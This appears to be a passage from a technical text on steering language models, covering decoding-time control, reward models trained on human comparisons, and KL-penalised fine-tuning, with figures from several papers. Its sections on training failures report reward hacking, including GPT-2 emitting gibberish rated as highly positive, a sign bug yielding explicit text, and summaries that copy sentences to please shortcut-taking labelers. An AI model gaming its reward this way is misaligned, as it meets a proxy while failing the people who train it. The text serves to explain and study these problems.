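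CTRL builds control into the model's weights, so it needs no second model during generation. However, its developers had to choose the control codes before a training run that took about two weeks on 256 processor cores. Each code also reproduces the other typical features of its source. CTRL learned positive and negative ratings from Amazon reviews, and when other researchers used it to continue a novel in a positive tone, readers thought 29% of the continuations resembled Amazon reviews.

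That test comes from Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), who proposed a different use for control codes in *GeDi*. They fine-tuned a small model with one code for positive film reviews and another for negative ones. During generation, this model predicts the next token twice, once under each code, and Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a classification. Suppose "cinematic" has a probability of 0.10 under both codes, while "delightful" has 0.04 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative one. If the two classes are equally likely and the earlier text favours neither, the scores are

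- "cinematic": 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.5
- "delightful": 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8

"Cinematic" is a likely word in a film review, but it gets no advantage because it is equally common in positive and negative reviews. Patterns shared by both classes cancel out, leaving only the difference in sentiment. Two predictions, one for each class, are enough to score the entire vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to process every candidate.

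GeDi multiplies these scores, raised to a power, by the probabilities from a larger base model, then removes many of the tokens with low scores. Krause and colleagues used a guide with 345 million parameters to steer a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion, and asked people to rate continuations of 50 book openings. When they generated positive text directly from the small model, 61% of it looked like film reviews, compared with 2% when they used the model only as a guide. GeDi's positive texts scored 3.65 out of 5 for positivity and PPLM's 3.53, a small difference on so few openings. Its negative texts scored 1.98, much lower than PPLM's 2.62. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token with GeDi, 3.116 with PPLM and 0.060 with the base model alone.

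Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the conversion into class probabilities and worked directly with logits. They fine-tuned one small model, the expert, on text with the attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text with the opposite attribute. The steered logits are

z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

where z comes from the base model, z⁺ from the expert, z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. This multiplies each token's base probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α. For "delightful" in the example above, the ratio is 4. At α = 3.2, the value that Liu and colleagues used for sentiment, its base probability is multiplied by about 84 before rescaling.

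Such large factors could make a nonsensical token probable, so DExperts first limits the choice to the base model's most likely tokens, which together account for 90% of the probability. The experts can change the ranking of these tokens but can't add others. Each sentiment expert needed only about 5,000 film reviews for training, and even the largest took less than four minutes to train on one graphics processor.

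Liu and colleagues compared the methods on web page openings that GPT-2 continued with positive sentiment about half the time. They measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2, and lower perplexity suggests more fluent text. The times are for 20-token continuations in their separate test on toxic language.

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 50.0% | 29.3 | 0.09 |
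| CTRL | 61.8% | 43.8 | not measured |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 142.1 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 58.4 | 0.28 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 45.8 | 0.33 |

PPLM was too slow for Liu and colleagues to tune for sentiment, so its weak control here is partly due to its settings. A few very garbled continuations also account for its high perplexity.

No method reliably steered continuations against the sentiment of the opening. On openings that GPT-2 had continued negatively in all 25 attempts, DExperts made 36% of continuations positive, GeDi 27% and PPLM 9%. Using the anti-expert alone, which only steers away from negative text, made just 4% positive, since text that isn't negative can be neutral.

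### Why training the weights became the default

Early comparisons did not show that training the weights gave better control than steering during decoding. Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM, combined with best-of-n selection, to the GPT-2 model that Ziegler's group had trained by reinforcement learning to write positively. People judged 84% of PPLM's passages to be positive but only 13% of the trained model's, although a separate sentiment classifier rated 78% of the trained model's passages as positive. The comparison may also have been unfair, because it used openings like "The potato", whereas Ziegler's group had trained the model to continue excerpts from books.

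Slowness was a clearer disadvantage of decoding-time control, especially in conversation. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) applied PPLM to a chatbot and found it far too slow for live use. They therefore generated responses with PPLM in advance and trained adapters on them. Adapters are small layers added to the model, and training them left the original weights unchanged. Each adapter increased the model's size by less than 1.5%.

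The adapters took 0.123 seconds per token, compared with 148.5 for PPLM. Krause's group measured only 3.1 seconds for PPLM, so the exact ratio depends heavily on the set-up. The adapters also controlled the output better than PPLM, which had produced their training data. An independent classifier found the intended style or topic in 70% of the adapters' responses and 50% of PPLM's, and human judges also ranked the adapters higher. However, the responses became less varied, as the share of distinct words fell from 0.24 to 0.17. Negative replies, for example, relied heavily on "horrible", "terrible" and "worst".

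In *Plug and Play with Prompts*, Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead steered the model through its prompt, using a classifier's gradient to train a short sequence of input vectors placed before the user's text. Training took as few as 480 openings, and afterwards the classifier was no longer needed to steer each token. On film-review sentiment, the output had the intended style 61% of the time, about the same as PPLM's 58%, and was more fluent. GeDi reached 70%, but its output was less fluent, with a perplexity of 127 compared with 25 for the trained prompt. Like PPLM, the method needed a fluency term, because without one the vectors soon led the model to produce incoherent text that the classifier scored highly.

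GeDi and DExperts took only about two to four times as long as the base model, so speed is only part of the difficulty with decoding-time control. An assistant's answer also has to be correct, relevant, polite and safe at once. Decoding-time control would need a reliable prefix score for this whole combination, or a separate score and strength setting for each part. Training on people's overall judgments puts the combination into one set of weights. A model trained to follow instructions can also change its tone or topic when a user asks in ordinary language, whereas CTRL relied on a fixed list of control codes.

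### Later forms of decoding-time control

Proxy tuning, from 2024, reuses the DExperts formula for instruction following. A small model trained to follow instructions serves as the expert, and the same model before that training serves as the anti-expert. Proxy tuning adds the difference between their logits to the logits of a much larger base model. If training raised a token's logit from 1 to 3 in the small model, the large model's logit for that token also rises by 2. This can help when developers can read a model's logits but can't change its weights.

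Value-guided decoding extends FUDGE from yes-or-no attributes to any reward. A network learns a value function, which predicts the final reward from a prefix, and the program favours tokens with high predictions. SeqGAN estimated the same quantity during training by completing each prefix several times. Reward-guided decoding sometimes skips the extra network and applies an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text, which brings back the problem of judging prefixes as if they were complete.

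Activation steering is closer to PPLM, but it does not compute a new gradient for every token. Researchers record a model's activations on texts with and without a trait, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the resulting vector to the activations during generation. This adds almost no computation per token, but it has not replaced simpler methods. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues found that plain prompting controlled the output better than any steering technique they tested.

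Researchers have also returned to steering models during training. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used steering vectors to counter traits, such as flattery, that models can pick up during fine-tuning. Subtracting a trait's vector during generation reduced the trait but could also make the model less capable. Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better, because the vector already supplied the trait, so training shifted the weights less towards it.

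Decoding-time control remains common where a program can check a prefix exactly. Many services guarantee output in a data format such as JSON by giving zero probability to any token that would break the format. This is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule with a classifier that always scores 0 or 1. Yang and Klein had already noted that rules that can be checked exactly can work perfectly, but topic and formality can't be checked this way.

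*Constitutional Classifiers*, which Anthropic published in 2025, describes a safety filter that estimates after each token whether the complete response will be harmful. The filter makes the same kind of prediction as FUDGE's classifier, but uses it to stop the response rather than to choose the next token.

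## Learning a reward from human judgments

People's overall judgments can cover what a single-attribute classifier leaves out, but they are expensive. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories and to summarize, each run required scores for two million texts. They never had more than 60,000 human labels, so they needed a reward model. The quality of such a model depends on what developers ask people to do and how consistently people do it. Researchers in machine translation had already studied both questions.

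### Kinds of feedback

One example in the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) is a Portuguese sentence that means "The best food in the world is Portuguese". A system has translated it as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". A person could respond to this translation in several ways:

| Feedback | What the person provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A number, such as 0.7 or three stars | Which words are wrong |
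| Comparison | A choice between this translation and another | Whether either one is good |
| Correction | The same sentence with "best" and "is" | Which error matters more |
| Comment | "The meaning is reversed" | A number to train on |
| Implicit signal | Ordinary behaviour, such as a click | Why the person did it |

Ratings and comparisons are quick to collect and easy to train on, but they contain little information. In the survey's example, the mistranslation gets a score of 0.7, which does not show that one wrong word has reversed the meaning.

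Direct human feedback was still rare in the 2010s. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 22 papers from 2014 to 2019 that adapted language systems to human preferences, and few of them used it. Many simulated it by measuring similarity to reference texts, and others relied on implicit signals such as the sentiment of a user's replies. The section on the KL penalty describes a chatbot trained on such signals.

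Translation services could collect direct ratings at little cost because users were already reading the output. But a user sees only one translation and can rate only that one. This kind of rating, which researchers call bandit feedback after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, is enough to train a model with REINFORCE.

### Simulated raters

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested how much noise such learning could tolerate. Their raters were programs that computed a BLEU score for each sentence and then distorted it in one of three ways:

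- Coarse raters rounded the score to a few levels, like stars.
- Noisy raters added random error. Nguyen and colleagues set its size from crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 translations, where a translation that averaged 50 out of 100 could easily get 20 from one person and 80 from another.
- Skewed raters raised the score, a number between 0 and 1, to a power. A very harsh rater used the fourth power, which turns 0.5 into 0.06.

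The translation models first learned from about 190,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. They then made one pass through about 165,000 sentences, producing one translation of each and receiving one score for it. A second network predicted the expected score, which served as the baseline. With undistorted scores, average sentence-level BLEU rose by 2.82 points for German–English and 1.08 for Chinese–English.

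Rounding did no harm as long as at least six levels remained, and even rounding to 0 or 1 gave a gain of at least a point. Random error did the most damage, reducing the gain by about 30% at the level measured in people. The harshest skew reduced the gain by up to 35%, but milder skews made little difference.

These results made learning from real users look feasible, but the simulated raters were easier to learn from than people. The simulation's random errors were independent and centred on the correct score, so they tended to cancel out over many thousands of ratings. The skewed raters were too harsh or too generous, but they still ranked the translations correctly. None of the simulated raters consistently preferred worse translations, whereas real people might if something other than quality influenced their ratings.

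### Star ratings on eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) tried real ratings. The online marketplace eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish and let shoppers rate each translation from one to five stars. The dataset had 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles averaged five stars.

Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again. The correlation between their average ratings and the shoppers' was −0.05, practically zero. The annotators also agreed poorly with one another, with a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They weren't clearly better judges than the shoppers. Shoppers gave one star to the title of a packet of bean seeds and the annotators gave it 4.66, although the translation had left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" from one variety's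 name to another's. Shoppers may also have been rating the product, its photograph or their purchase.

Using the ratings as a reward did not improve the translation model, which scored 28.38 BLEU before training and 28.19 afterwards. Kreutzer and colleagues got the same 28.19 when they shuffled the ratings at random among the translations. The same kind of training had worked with simulated scores, so the ratings are a more likely cause of the failure than the algorithm.

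Ignoring the ratings worked much better. The model had never seen product titles, and training it to imitate all the logged translations raised BLEU from 28.38 to 34.47. Using only the five-star translations gave 34.35, and a random selection of the same size gave 34.16. The differences among these three scores were not statistically significant. Without the random selection as a control, the gain from the five-star translations would have looked like a success for human feedback.

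Clicks were more informative. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found products and showed their titles in Spanish. Kreutzer and colleagues collected 164,065 cases in which the shopper then clicked on a title, and rewarded the model for using the shopper's words. For example, when a shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that translated "lock" as "cerradura", the reward favoured "candado".

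Training with this reward raised the share of query words that appeared in the titles to 68.1%, from 63.2% when the model imitated the logged translations. BLEU barely changed, from 34.39 to 34.52. The model therefore learned shoppers' vocabulary from the clicks more than it improved at translation in general. Kreutzer and colleagues also had to mix the reward with ordinary prediction training, because otherwise the model would have learned to output only the query words.

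### The comparison loss

One response to unreliable ratings is to ask people which of two texts is better. This requires a way to turn choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each text a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is the softmax from the first section, applied to two texts instead of a vocabulary. The reward model computes the scores, and the loss for each comparison is −log P(the person's choice). Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. It predicts that people choose A with probability 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, and if the person chooses B, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31.

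Training lowers the average loss by raising the score of the chosen text and lowering the score of the other. The gradient on each score has size 1 − P(choice), so it is 0.27 when the person chooses A, as expected, and 0.73 when they unexpectedly choose B.

The share of people who prefer one answer to another determines how far apart the model's scores for them should be. If 75% of people prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log 3, about 1.1. If 75% also prefer B to C, then the scores for A and C differ by about 2.2, and the model predicts that 90% of people prefer A to C, even if no one has compared them. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

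The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions, so developers have to choose the zero point themselves, for instance by setting the average reward to zero. For the same reason, no particular score naturally marks a text as good enough.

### Comparing clips of robots and games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this loss to train agents with neural networks. They wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognize but can't easily demonstrate or describe in a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Three processes ran at the same time:

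1. The policy acted in the simulation and learned from the current reward model's scores.
2. People watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equal or say that they couldn't compare them.
3. The reward model trained on all the choices so far. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards for its individual moments.

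Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of choices were random, because people sometimes press the wrong button. Without this assumption, one slip can dominate training. If two clips' scores differ by 10 and the person picks the lower-scoring clip, the assumption reduces the loss from 10 to 3. The researchers also trained several reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

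The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the task's true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 comparisons the agents learned most of them to some degree. The Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time.

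Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model was then trained only on the behaviour of an unskilled policy, and as the policy improved it reached situations that nobody had judged. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless volleys. The learned reward failed because the policy had moved away from the data, an early example of this problem, so Christiano and colleagues recommended collecting judgments throughout training.

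### Are comparisons better than ratings?

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested whether this held for translations in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations of different quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others chose the better translation in each pair. The researchers repeated some items to check whether each person gave the same judgment both times.

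Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. They then fitted a reward model to each kind of feedback and trained a translation model on its scores.

| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement of people with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of the learned reward with a reference-based score | 0.22 | 0.13 |
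| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

People agreed with each other about as often when rating as when comparing. Kreutzer and colleagues then standardized the ratings by subtracting each person's average and dividing by that person's standard deviation. This removed the difference between strict and generous raters and raised agreement to 0.28, higher than for comparisons, which can't be standardized this way. People seemed more consistent with themselves when comparing, but with so few raters this difference could be chance.

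The students found comparisons slightly easier overall, but they had trouble with pairs of similar or equally bad translations. When they rated single translations, they found it hard to weigh different kinds of errors against each other.

The experiment does not show that ratings are better in general. The same 800 translations gave 800 rated items but only 400 pairs, so the comparison-based reward model had less to learn from. Both differences in the learned rewards were small, and Kreutzer and colleagues measured the final translations with BLEU, not with human judges. They found more robust evidence that a reward model helps when labels are scarce. Training directly on the 800 ratings brought BLEU only to 27.5 because the translation model overfitted to them. A reward model could score as many new translations as needed.

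Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, found that on the robot tasks, fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to scores. Their scores came from the simulator's true reward, so human inconsistency could not explain the difference. They suspected that scores did worse because the rewards varied widely in size, which made exact values hard to predict. On Atari games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither comparisons nor scores worked consistently better. Both groups' results suggest that ratings can work well if developers first put them on a common scale.

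Practical problems also led developers to comparisons. In an early version of Ziegler's project, labelers scored texts from 1 to 10. Many scores fell around 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks by following a simple rule. The scores also drifted during training, as labelers got used to the improving output. Comparisons avoid this drift because labelers judge each text only against others from the same point in training.

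*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticized researchers for promoting comparisons for summaries and language models without evaluating how reliable those comparisons were. This is slightly unfair to Ziegler's group, which published how often its labelers agreed but had no matching figures for ratings.

### A summary reward from existing ratings

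Comparisons can also be derived from ratings of individual summaries. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) reused ratings that other researchers had collected to evaluate summarizers. The data covered 500 news articles, each with one human-written summary and four from different systems, and five crowd workers had rated every summary. Each article's five summaries form ten pairs, and the summary with the higher average rating in each pair can be treated as the preferred one.

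Böhm and colleagues first used these ratings to check ROUGE, the standard reward for summarizers at the time. ROUGE can rank whole systems fairly well when averaged over many articles, but a reward for training a policy must identify the best of several summaries of the same article. On that task, ROUGE's rank correlation with the human ratings was below 0.3, and more than half of the summaries it scored as good were not good according to people.

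Their reward model encoded the article and the summary with BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, and a small trainable network turned BERT's output into a score. It needed no reference summary. On unseen articles, its correlation with the ratings was 0.51 when they trained it with the comparison loss and 0.49 when they fitted it to the ratings directly. The choice of loss mattered much less than the use of BERT, since the best reward model without BERT reached only 0.40.

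They then trained two summarizers on the learned reward. One selected sentences from the article, and five readers gave its summaries an average of 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems. This summarizer also received a fixed bonus for choosing any of the article's first three sentences, so the learned reward doesn't explain its higher ratings by itself. The second experiment isolated the effect of the learned reward better, because Böhm and colleagues trained the same system once on ROUGE and once on the learned reward. The learned reward lowered the system's ROUGE-1 score from 40.9 to 39.2 but raised its human rating from 1.75 to 2.20.

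The human evaluations were small, with 30 articles in the first experiment and 20 in the second. Both policies mainly selected sentences that a journalist had written. In the second system, a separate model that was not trained on the reward rephrased the selected sentences and sometimes introduced mistakes, such as attributing one boxer's promise to be on time to his opponent. The experiments did not test what a policy would do if it trained on such a reward and chose every word.

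### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on human choices

Ziegler and colleagues gave the policy this freedom. They started both the policy and the reward model from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For the reward model, they replaced the layer that produces the logits with one that produces a single number, so the model began with what GPT-2 had learned about language and only had to learn what people preferred.

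They tried to use one network as both the policy and the reward model, but failed. The policy trained on two million texts and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, so keeping the shared network good at both tasks required repeating the labels so many times that it overfitted.

Labelers read an opening or an article and chose the best of four outputs, which made better use of their reading time than a choice of two. The comparison loss extends directly to four options. If b is the chosen output,

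loss = −log( e^r(b) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4)) )

For scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the reward model predicts that people choose the first output with probability 0.61. The loss is 0.49 if they choose that output and 2.49 if they choose the last one. The policy was then trained on this reward minus the KL penalty, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO is a successor to REINFORCE that limits how much each update can change the policy.

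The first tasks were about style. The policy wrote 24-token continuations of excerpts from novels, and labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation or the most "vividly descriptive" one. People preferred a policy trained with 5,000 labels to the original GPT-2 for 88% of excerpts on the sentiment task and 86% on the descriptive one. Using 20,000 labels did not noticeably improve the result. GPT-2 had probably already learned to represent sentiment, so a few labels were enough to identify it.

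For 77% of excerpts, people also preferred the sentiment policy to the one trained on the Amazon review classifier. The samples suggest that this was because the labelers had been told to consider the moods of the characters and narrator, which the classifier had not learned to do from product reviews. In a scene with two characters, Ailia and Gunnar, the classifier's policy wrote "I love this. I love this whole room", which would suit a hotel review. The policy trained on human choices had Gunnar smile at Ailia and wait for her to smile back.

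The policy trained on human choices produced its own repeated patterns. In another scene, three people walk up to a policeman at a counter, and he smiles at them in all three printed continuations.

### Summaries that copied the article

Ziegler and colleagues then trained policies to summarize news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They collected 60,000 labels for each dataset. They asked labelers to choose useful summaries that stated the important points accurately, and to penalize summaries containing information that was not in the text.

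The resulting policies mostly copied whole sentences. The table shows the share of comparisons that the policy won, as decided by majority vote of three labelers, followed by two measures of its output.

| | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Preferred to GPT-2 trained to predict human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Preferred to the human summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
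| Preferred to the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Sentences copied whole | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 | 29 |

The network's design did not encourage copying, and the policies copied selectively. On Reddit, the policy's summary began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or a filler like "okay". The original GPT-2 skipped such openings too, so the policy may not have learned this from the reward.

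Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 already copied some sentences, those summaries were true, and labelers were told to penalize false statements but not copying. The accuracy counts support this. The model trained to predict human summaries wrote in its own words far more often, but only 8 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 19 of its 30 news summaries were accurate. It often swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together. A careful reader would also prefer copying to summaries with these errors.

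The second explanation is that labelers took a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the article is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is true, so a labeler who rewards copying can work faster. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its author's own summary 97% of the time, which Ziegler and colleagues found hard to explain any other way.

This result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks, because many of the human summaries were poor. One Reddit user had summarized a long post about a musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The texts were also cut off at 500 tokens, so a human summary could mention something that appeared only in the missing part, and labelers were told to penalize that.

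The labelers' agreement rates are clearer evidence of a shortcut. When choosing the best of four texts, two labelers agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries, compared with 25% expected by chance. A labeler and a researcher agreed 44% of the time on sentiment but only 38% on summaries. So labelers agreed more with each other than with the researchers on summaries, as they would if they shared a habit that the researchers lacked. These rates come from only 100 questions per task, so the difference could be due to chance.

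Both explanations are probably partly right. Accuracy explains why the copying policies beat models that paraphrased badly. A shortcut is more likely to explain why labelers slightly preferred the first three sentences to a policy that could choose any sentences, since the beginning of a text is the easiest place to check. In either case, the reward model correctly learned to predict what these labelers chose, and they had no instructions to value a summary in new words. Ziegler and colleagues warned that testing a policy with the same labelers who trained it cannot reveal this kind of problem.

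When training started from the model that had learned to predict human summaries, copying fell to 6% of sentences on Reddit and 30% on news. Accuracy also fell, to 11 of 30 summaries on Reddit and 20 of 30 on news. With a model of that size and those labels, the researchers could not get summaries that were both original and accurate.

### Mistakes in the training process

Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, so some disagreement came from the task itself. A labeler often had to choose among four summaries with different faults, and reasonable people ranked the faults differently. This disagreement also made careless workers hard to detect. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it, because two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both exist.

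Collecting labels during training made quality control harder still. After the Pong result, Ziegler and colleagues expected to need fresh judgments of the policy's current output, and they retrained the reward model 19 times during each run that collected them. The fresh judgments made no difference on the style tasks. For summaries, people preferred the policy trained with fresh judgments in about 65% of comparisons with a policy trained only on judgments of GPT-2's original output, although the researchers cautioned that results varied a lot between runs.

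But labels had to arrive quickly, and an error in any part of the system stopped all of it. By the time the labeling company identified a poor worker, the reward model had sometimes already trained on that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it was better to collect a large batch of labels, train the policy with the reward model fixed, and then collect another batch using the new policy. Stiennon's group worked in batches when they returned to summarization in 2020.

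Two other failures involved the KL penalty. In the style tasks, labelers judged only the style, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it and trained on the sentiment classifier, the policy continued three unrelated story openings with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier assigned such text a 99.97% probability of being positive. Adding a bonus for more random output changed some of the words, but the text was still gibberish.

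The other failure was a programming error that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but with both reversed, the policy was trained to produce the text labelers would like least while still writing natural English. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line stop production.

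## The KL penalty and the distribution it aims at

When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty, GPT-2 began to write gibberish that earned an almost perfect reward, so the training algorithm had not failed. A KL penalty changes which policy is best, and the new optimum has an exact formula.

### The objective and its optimum

For a policy π, a base model ρ and a reward r, the KL-penalized objective is

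J(π) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ ρ)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Since the KL divergence is an average log ratio, developers can apply the penalty to each text separately by replacing its reward with

r(y) − β × log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy has made a text 100 times as probable as it was under the base model. The natural log of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty subtracts 0.46 from the text's reward. A text that has become less probable gets a bonus.

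This modified reward depends on the policy, whereas REINFORCE is normally derived for a fixed reward. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) shows that the extra term this dependence adds to the gradient averages to zero, so the ordinary update still works.

To find the best policy, define the tilted distribution

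p(y) = ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all texts, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs gives log p(y) = log ρ(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. The divergence of any policy from p is therefore

KL(π ‖ p) = E[log π(y) − log p(y)]

= E[log π(y) − log ρ(y)] − E[r(y)]/β + log Z

= KL(π ‖ ρ) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ p)

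The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals p. The tilted distribution is therefore the single best policy, and maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the divergence from p. Ziegler and colleagues stated this optimum without deriving it, and Korbak and colleagues published the proof.

### A worked example

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses a model with five possible outputs. The first three get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0. Tilting multiplies the base probability of each rewarded output by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and 54.6 for β = 0.25, and then rescales all five probabilities to sum to 1.

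| Output | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.196 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.322 | 0.432 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.263 | 0.354 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Total on rewarded outputs | | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1 |
| KL divergence from base, in nats | | 0 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

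Output 2 is 2.2 times as probable as output 1 in every column. Outputs with equal rewards keep their relative odds because tilting multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The optimal policy therefore shifts probability away from bad outputs without losing variety among equally good ones.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards and on the base model. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the tilted distribution as halving β, so Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to give scores with mean 0 and variance 1 on the base model's outputs. Dymetman calculates that putting 90% of the probability on rewarded outputs requires a β of 0.45 if the base model produces them half the time, but 0.23 if it produces them 10% of the time.

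### The same target as Bayes' rule

Suppose the reward is the log of a classifier's probability that a text has some attribute a, such as positive sentiment, and β is 1. Then e^(r(y)/β) is simply P(a | y), and the tilted distribution becomes

p(y) = ρ(y) × P(a | y) / P(a)

This is Bayes' rule for the probability of a text given that it has the attribute. Decoding-time methods such as FUDGE approximate the same distribution one token at a time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains the policy to sample from it directly.

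A strength setting of 3, which raises the classifier's term to the power of 3 during decoding, corresponds to β = 1/3. If "dated", "central" and "lovely" in the earlier hotel example were complete texts, the columns for the ordinary and the cubed classifier would give the optimal policies for β = 1 and β = 1/3.

Ziegler's group used log odds as the reward in their classifier experiment, which gives a different target. In the earlier example, a classifier scores a sensible sentence at 0.900 and a string of praise at 0.999. With log-probability as the reward and β = 1, tilting raises the string's probability relative to the sentence's by a factor of 0.999/0.900, or 1.11. With log odds the factor is 999/9, or 111. A log-probability can't rise above 0, so once the classifier is fairly sure, further certainty adds little reward. Log odds have no such ceiling, so keeping the text natural depends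 more on the penalty.

### From control theory to melodies

The penalty comes from control theory. In the 2000s Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen studied problems in which an agent is penalised for departing from a default behaviour, an approach now known as KL control. Jaques, Gu and colleagues brought it to sequence generation in *Sequence Tutor* (2017).

Earlier systems such as MIXER used pretraining only as a starting point, so training on the reward could overwrite what the model had learned. Sequence Tutor kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network. At every step the copy supplied its probability for the next token, and the objective penalized divergence from the copy's probabilities. Ziegler's group later adopted the penalty from this line of work.

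In the first test, Jaques and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. The melodies it generated wandered, and 63% of their notes were in passages that repeated one note excessively. The reward encoded rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and resolving large leaps, with a penalty of 100 for each excessive repetition. Jaques and colleagues tried three versions of the training algorithm.

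All three versions nearly eliminated the repetition. In the best versions, about 75% of notes belonged to a motif, up from 6%. Some other measures got worse. One version played 29% of its notes out of key, compared with 0.1% for the original network. Listeners compared pairs of melodies, giving 192 ratings, and rated all three versions significantly higher than the original network.

Jaques and colleagues also trained a network on the rules alone. The frozen copy assigned this network's notes a typical probability of about 0.026, almost exactly the 1/38 chance of picking any one of the 38 possible actions at random. The network had therefore kept practically nothing of what it learned from real songs. Listeners did not hear its melodies, so the listening test supports adding the rules, but only the probabilities support the penalty.

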